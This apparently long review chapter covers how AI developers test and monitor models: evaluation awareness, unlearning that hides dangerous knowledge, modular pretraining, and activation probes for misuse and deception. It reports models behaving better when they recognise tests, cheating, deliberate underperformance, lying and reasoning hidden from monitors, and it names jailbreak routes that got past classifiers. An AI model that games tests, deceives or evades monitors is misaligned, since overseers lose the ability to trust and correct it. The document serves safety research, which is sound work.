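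For comparison, the researchers ran the tool on 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic. It flagged two of them, or 4%, which they took as an approximate noise floor. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags were not simply noise. But with only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be as high as about 14%, and a score just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. The tool also flags a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so even rare mistakes in the descriptions can produce many false flags. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the tool would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts.

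The tool can miss awareness too. On a blackmail test, the model mentioned testing more often than the tool detected awareness. The remarks took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to a remark showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested, and recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

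They checked the measure by changing how test-like the situation should seem to the model. Steering Opus 4.6 towards test awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This check is partly circular, because steering changes the same activations that the tool reads. A better check is to rewrite the prompts to be more realistic. When they did this across 11 evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

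Anthropic's newer models show more signs of recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge decided whether internal recognition of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

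Anthropic had attempted such an estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, suppression made that model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. These results are similar to those for Sonnet 4.5, and it is again unclear whether suppression removes awareness or caution.

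### More realistic tests

Testers can also try to disguise the test so that the model doesn't recognise it. They might rewrite an exam question about an unknown compound as a message from a chemist who has just run a sample and wants help reading the result. This leaves the model unmodified, which avoids the risk that a steering vector will damage it or carry unwanted content.

Anthropic has used realistic settings as well as steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for the model. In the explanation Willison quotes, Anthropic said it expected that the model also recognised the tests when it said nothing, and that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* recounts that Anthropic relied on pilot use within the company and on simulated environments that it believed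 the model could not distinguish from real use.

In 2026 OpenAI tested a new model on about 1.3 million real past conversations by removing the old model's last response and having the new one write its own. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all of the artificial benchmarks. But replayed conversations seldom contain the high-stakes opportunities to misbehave that Anthropic built its scenarios to create.

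A behavioural test can directly measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. The experiment also adds awareness, whereas Anthropic's method tries to remove it. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, it might cheat more than 34% of the time in real use.

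### What the internal evidence adds

Realistic tests also have a weakness, since testers have to judge whether the model was fooled. A measure of test awareness can help even if it only shows which of two versions of a test the model is less likely to recognise. Testers could then rewrite the most recognisable tests and give more weight to results from the least recognisable. They would need a more dependable measure than any Donnelly's group tried, but it wouldn't have to be based on a circuit.

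Testing a model with its awareness of tests suppressed is still a behavioural test, but of a modified model. For Sonnet 4.5, it showed that the original rate of zero misbehaviour on some tests depended partly on internal directions related to fiction and testing, which the ordinary results could not have revealed. The misbehaviour rate in similar situations in real use could be lower than the 8% or 9% found under suppression if suppression also removed caution, or higher if the model still partly recognised the tests.

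The evidence is somewhat stronger when used to compare the models. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the 100 scenarios than Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%). On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's exceeded 40%. Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the tests, in which case its figures are too low and the comparison understates the improvement. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of Sonnet 4.5's better results but not all of them, and that it still needed to see the model act in fully realistic, high-stakes situations.

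## Removing dangerous knowledge

A good test result can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Language models learn from their training text how to attack computer systems, and possibly how to make biological weapons. One response is unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Developers usually judge the result by asking the model questions about the subject. If its score on a four-option test falls to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the unlearning looks complete.

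But the score shows only that the model no longer answers questions in that form correctly. Meng's group proposed that MLPs first retrieve what the model knows about a subject, and later components turn part of it into an answer. Further training can interfere with either stage. If it affects only the second, the model still retrieves the knowledge, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

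In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only makes it harder to reach. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. If the models had lost those other facts, the retraining should not have brought them back. But accuracy on them returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on later research at Anthropic.

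New questions are sometimes enough to recover knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that passed the standard tests did worse when the researchers changed the questions and prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a maximum recovery rate of 84.3%.

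### Where a model looks a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) examines whether unlearning can reach the first stage of recall. The study used three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and a list of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. This suggests that those layers add the sport to the residual stream, so the researchers chose the MLPs there.

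The facts in CounterFact have too many different answers for this kind of probe, so the researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly raise the right answer's logit above a wrong one's. They then looked for the MLPs that pass information to those components, and treated these MLPs as the lookup stage.

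Output-based methods such as causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, rank components by how much they change the final answer, so they tend to pick the ones that turn knowledge into an answer. On CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the MLP parameters in this later stage but only 9% of those in the earlier lookup stage. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively.

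Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components. In one experiment, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns of figures show how often a model still gave the right answer, first when completing a sentence like those used in the unlearning and then in a multiple-choice question:

| Components trained | Completing the sentence | Multiple choice | MMLU (general knowledge) |
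|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the components that attribution patching chose stopped the model from ever completing the sentence correctly, but it still picked the right sport in three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs worked in both formats, and training the whole model mostly did too. The large gap in the table is between output-based localisation and the methods that worked, so choosing the wrong components was much worse than not choosing at all.

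This experiment also has a loophole. A model could do well by never answering "basketball", because none of the athletes whose sports it had to remember played basketball. The 11% score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model did this to some extent.

In a second experiment, which closes the loophole, Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. Only lookup training carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where it produced the new answer more often than the other methods by over 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, it also did best on paraphrases when the researchers edited all the facts together, and it changed slightly fewer neighbouring facts by mistake.

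### What remained after the edit

Guo and colleagues next used probes to look for the old answers inside the edited models. After output-based training, the probes could still read an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, even though the model now named another sport. After lookup training, they found the original sport least often. But the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers, so training those layers was likely to change what the probes found. This makes the probe result for lookup training weaker evidence than it looks, but doesn't affect the multiple-choice results.

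They also retrained the models on the real sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, while those edited with lookup training recovered only about 20%. In the paper's appendix, however, training the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of components gave results competitive with lookup training. On CounterFact, models regained no more than 7% accuracy after any of the methods, so the test was too weak to distinguish between them.

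Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues agree, and suggest this is because tracing finds the parts that most affect the output, while an editor needs the parts that supply the knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that knowing what a component does can help more than just knowing that it matters. Editing the parts that supply the knowledge has a clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when questions are reworded, but the advantage is doubtful when the model is retrained.

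The understanding was also quite coarse. On CounterFact the lookup stage contained about 1.1 billion parameters, and nobody had worked out how they store a fact. An athlete's sport is a much simpler target than a field such as cybersecurity, where facts support one another and many have harmless uses.

### Neurons in models trained to forget

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

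Part of the evidence came from scoring the same questions in two ways. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

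That check uses only the model's outputs. To find out what had lowered the scores, Shone and Dunlap compared each model's neurons with those of the original model, as in their audits. In some models, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation, but other text does not. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor because it depends on a trigger in the input. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way.

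With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the network, and layers close to the output then suppressed it. Some neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

Interventions supported this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models trained with the methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

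The K-FADE and CUT results are the best argument here for examining a model's internals. These models began below 50%, so a tester relying on the ranking of answers would probably have concluded that they had lost most of the knowledge. The nine models that did poorly on the ranking test may therefore retain more knowledge than that test measured.

Still, Deeb and Roger's retraining test had recovered most of the hidden knowledge two years earlier, without anyone examining a neuron. The neuron analysis explains why a score fell, which could help a developer improve an unlearning method. But all these tests use multiple-choice questions, which don't measure how much a model could help an attacker.

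### Why facts are hard to remove

It is difficult to remove one fact from a model without damaging others because facts share neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the tool's name could also weaken the model's recall of the Gospel's author.

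Each fact also depends on many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, between 44 and 273 neurons had to be removed before the model got the fact wrong. Intervening on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Borges, another famous Latin American writer. This is roughly what real forgetting should look like, since the model gives a plausible answer based on the information it retains. In most of the unlearned models, by contrast, the right answer still ranked highest.

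A model's history can affect how quickly it learns a capability, even when its answers match those of other models. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two students to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned a certain capability. One student started from weights that already encoded the capability, and the other from random weights. Both ended up with the same outputs as the model they copied. When the researchers then tried to teach all three models the capability, the first student relearned it quickly, while the other student and the original model learned it slowly.

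No test of ordinary answers could have distinguished the two students. The post's author suspects that nobody will find an efficient way to make a finished model forget something robustly. Damaging the network enough seems necessary but may not be sufficient. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) similarly argues that methods relying only on ordinary gradient training deactivate a capability without removing it. Guo and colleagues' lookup method, which also used ordinary gradient training, reduced but did not eliminate the knowledge that came back after retraining.

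### Leaving the material out

Because dangerous knowledge is difficult to remove from a trained model, developers can try to keep the model from learning it. In data filtering, they delete documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge of the deleted documents to recover, but it may still work out some of what they contained. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model can combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces would affect legitimate uses. The same knowledge of viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A developer who wants to give vaccine researchers a model that knows virology has to train a second model without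 that knowledge for everyone else. With more subjects and user groups, training separate models soon becomes too expensive.

### A removable module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get several such models from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a few small MLPs to each of the network's ordinary MLPs, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined layer is

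core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the module for the first subject, and m₁ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines what can change:

1. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
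2. On general text, training updates the core. Sometimes a randomly chosen module runs as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

Afterwards, the developer switches off the virology module for users who shouldn't have access. Updating the core more often on virology text makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module. Much as with preventative steering, the separation probably works because the module already supplies much of what the virology text requires, which leaves less for the core to learn.

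Roland and colleagues compare models using a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record how well it predicts each subject as training proceeds. If another model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for knowledge the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the rest.

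Their first experiment used two million simple children's stories on 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules and compared GRAM with models trained on filtered data. Topics the developers wanted to keep had an average ratio of 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. On the other 44 topics, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.96. When the models were meant to lack knowledge of stories about deadlines, the ratio for those stories was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

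GRAM removed the topic about as thoroughly as filtering did, with a ratio of 0.61 against the filtered model's 0.65. The filtered model is the natural standard for judging GRAM because it never trained on that category. It still scored 0.65 because stories about deadlines use much the same language as other stories, so GRAM's 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of the knowledge survived.

The second experiment was more realistic. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. GRAM removed the targeted capabilities and preserved the others as well as filtering did. When some of the sensitive text was unlabelled, GRAM removed those capabilities far better than filtering. This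 matters because nobody can label a web-sized collection of text perfectly.

Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject, roughly an eightieth of what the full training set contained. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and substantially better than unlearning applied after training. The test represents an attacker with limited resources. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computation would recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

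Training five versions of a model takes a fifth as much compute with GRAM as with filtering, because GRAM needs one run instead of five. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the removed capabilities fell further behind those of an ordinary model, while the retained ones stayed close. That is encouraging, though 5 billion parameters is small for a modern language model.

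GRAM gives developers some of the control that researchers hope to get from studying circuits, without having to find a circuit. Developers know where the virology knowledge is because they decided where training would put it, and they don't need to know how the module uses it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents the method as a way to limit access while still serving trusted users. The switch protects a model only while the developer hosts it, because anyone with a copy that includes the module could turn it back on. A developer releasing the weights would have to delete the module first. The method also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't be applied to models that already exist.

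## Monitoring activations instead of text

If a language model can help with cyberattacks, some people will ask it to, and jailbreaks can get past its training to refuse. Companies therefore also run monitors, which check conversations as they happen. A monitor can be a second language model that reads the text, or a probe that reads the first model's activations.

### How a probe works

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a single score, and the score into a probability:

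score = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

To train a monitor, researchers collect requests labelled as attacks or harmless, run the model on them and save the activations. They then adjust w and b to lower the average loss, which is −log(p) for an attack and −log(1 − p) for a harmless request. With w = (1.5, 0.5), b = −1 and h = (2, −1), the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the request was an attack and 1.70 if it was harmless, in which case training will change w and b to lower the score. Once trained, the monitor flags any request that scores above a chosen threshold.

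A probe can be trained with labelled examples and access to the activations, without knowing which components write the information it reads or whether the model uses that information. The probe's vector w may even be a direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. In Bhalla's experiments, for example, probes detected topics perfectly but were poor at steering the model towards them.

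Probes also add very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

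Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and missed 8.6% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. At those error rates, the probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. An operator who blocked every flagged request would block about 77 harmless requests for each attack.

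Having a language model check the probe's flags would make them much more reliable. On the same kinds of request, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones and missed 8.6% of the attacks. If it read only the requests the probe had flagged, and the two made mistakes independently, it would flag about 84 attacks and 21 harmless requests. Four-fifths of the final flags would be right, and Flash would have read fewer than 1% of all requests. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a request that misleads one monitor is more likely to mislead the other.

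### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. In the research behind them, Kramár's team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from requests for help with ordinary security work. The team trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short requests and conversations, and then tested them on other inputs, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens of mostly computer code.

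A simple probe failed almost completely on the long prompts because it averaged the scores of all the tokens, so a short attack hardly affected the result. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of the long attacks.

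The probe that the team selected works on ten tokens at a time. It calculates a weighted average within each stretch of ten and uses the highest average as the score for the whole prompt. (It is a small neural network, not a strictly linear probe.) The table compares it with the simple probe and with Flash when prompted to classify the text:

| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
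|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
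| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When a probe uses the highest score, a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash (2.04%) but better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%). The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

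The probe and Flash also failed on different inputs. The probe was better on long attacks and known jailbreaks, while Flash was better on stories and conversations that gradually turned malicious. Google's combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, and a cheaper setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

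The team found these improvements by testing designs, not by learning how Gemini represents an attack. They partly automated the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, AlphaEvolve had closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe's result and the best possible one, and its final design scored 2.53%.

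### Anthropic's combined classifier

Anthropic's system looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its earlier monitors were language models that read the user's request and Claude's reply separately. Attackers got past them by scattering a question through computer code, or by having Claude replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced these monitors with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they added a probe to select which exchanges the classifier reads.

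The probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences and only later diverge. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this with two changes:

1. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm.
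2. They weighted the loss at each position t in proportion to e^(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score there.

If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, 0 and 4, the last gets 98% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless, even in an exchange that later becomes dangerous, but it is heavily penalised for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. Each change made jailbreaks less successful, and using both worked best.

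The probe also did better the more layers it read, so using localisation to restrict it to a few layers would not have helped. When it read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in a collection of past jailbreak attempts succeeded. This was almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is perhaps surprising, since another text classifier had labelled the probe's training data. One possible reason is that the probe reads the activations of the model that has to understand the request. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues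 in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher.

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a monitor's decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the whole system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the classifier that read every exchange. It would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attack, there would be 100 attacks per million, so at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct.

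People hired to break the system spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The rate of serious weaknesses was 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest among the systems Anthropic tested, compared with 0.019 for the earlier monitors. Because the new rate is based on only one discovery, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, so the improvement in robustness is uncertain, while the evidence that the system uses less compute is much stronger.

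### Detectors built from interpreted parts

A monitor can also use parts of the network that researchers have already interpreted. If they know which part responds to malware, they may not need labelled examples, and they should be able to see what the monitor is reacting to.

Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors needed no labels, because a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. The detectors usually did worse than trained classifiers, but they generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Neurons are therefore most useful for detecting new kinds of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

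Descriptions of neurons have become fairly accurate. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model given written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, in a comparison with random text. Monitoring is harder, because a neuron for password cracking may fire exactly as described and still stay inactive during most cyberattacks, and it will also fire when an administrator asks how to protect passwords.

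Features from sparse autoencoders have the same coverage problem, and researchers have usually tried to solve it by training a probe on many features at once. Google DeepMind's 2025 probes for harmful intent worked this way but did worse than ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. This may be partly because an autoencoder discards some information that an ordinary probe can still use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also note that supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders.

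Interpreted features have been more useful for finding out what a classifier has learned. In 2024 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described classifiers that used autoencoder features to detect dangerous requests. One feature responded to the formatting of academic publications, which was more common in the harmless training examples. The researchers used this to construct prompts that fooled the feature-based classifier, and the same prompts fooled a classifier trained on raw activations. That classifier had learned the same accidental cue, but this was not obvious from its weights. A developer can therefore use features to check the training data and still deploy a classifier trained on raw activations.

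### Reasoning that models do not write down

Google and Anthropic built these systems to catch users who misuse a model. Developers also need to catch misconduct by the model itself, especially when it works for hours as an agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the usual monitor for an agent is another language model that reads its actions and written reasoning. This approach works less well if the important reasoning never appears in the text.

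In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Lindsey wants to monitor activations partly because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

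But a probe doesn't recover the missing reasoning, because it is trained to detect only one property, which someone has to choose in advance and have labelled examples of. Labelled examples of a model's own misconduct are hard to get.

### Detecting deception

People can usually agree on whether a request asks for malware by reading it, but reading a reply isn't enough to label it deceptive, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false and is trying to mislead. The label therefore depends on the internal state that the probe is supposed to reveal. In the wrong-sum case described earlier, for example, researchers had to examine the internals of Claude Opus 4.6 before they could judge whether it had planned to deceive the user.

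Researchers commonly obtain examples of lies by telling a model to lie, giving it a dishonest role or training it to keep a secret. The "lie" label then correlates with other features of the examples, such as an instruction to lie, a fictional setting or a false sentence. A probe could learn to detect any of these instead of lying and still score perfectly on similar examples, just as the classifier trained on biased biographies could rely on gender. It might then miss a lie that nobody asked for.

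In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, using simple statements the model made when told to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probe in quite different situations, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. This is good evidence that a probe can learn more than the wording of its training examples. But if one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the probe's alarms would still be false, so it would be useful only for selecting replies to examine further.

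Later tests with a wider range of lies gave worse results. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) from seven datasets of lies and honest answers by four open-weight models, varying what the models lied about and why. The detectors they tried, some of which read activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did especially badly when the transcript alone couldn't show whether the model had lied, which is where a monitor that reads activations would be most useful. In another exercise that year, neither output tests nor simple internal methods let auditors consistently distinguish models that were underperforming on purpose from models that were just less capable.

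The probes that Donnelly's group trained to detect test awareness were similarly unreliable from one dataset to another. Probes for misuse also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but Google inserted known attacks into harmless code, found that its probes failed on long prompts, and fixed the problem. Probes for lying are harder to test this way because nobody has a comparable collection of lies that a model produced without being instructed to lie.

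Any monitor can become less reliable when someone optimises against it. Users may search for prompts that lower its score, and a model trained to lower the score may keep the behaviour but change the activations that revealed it.
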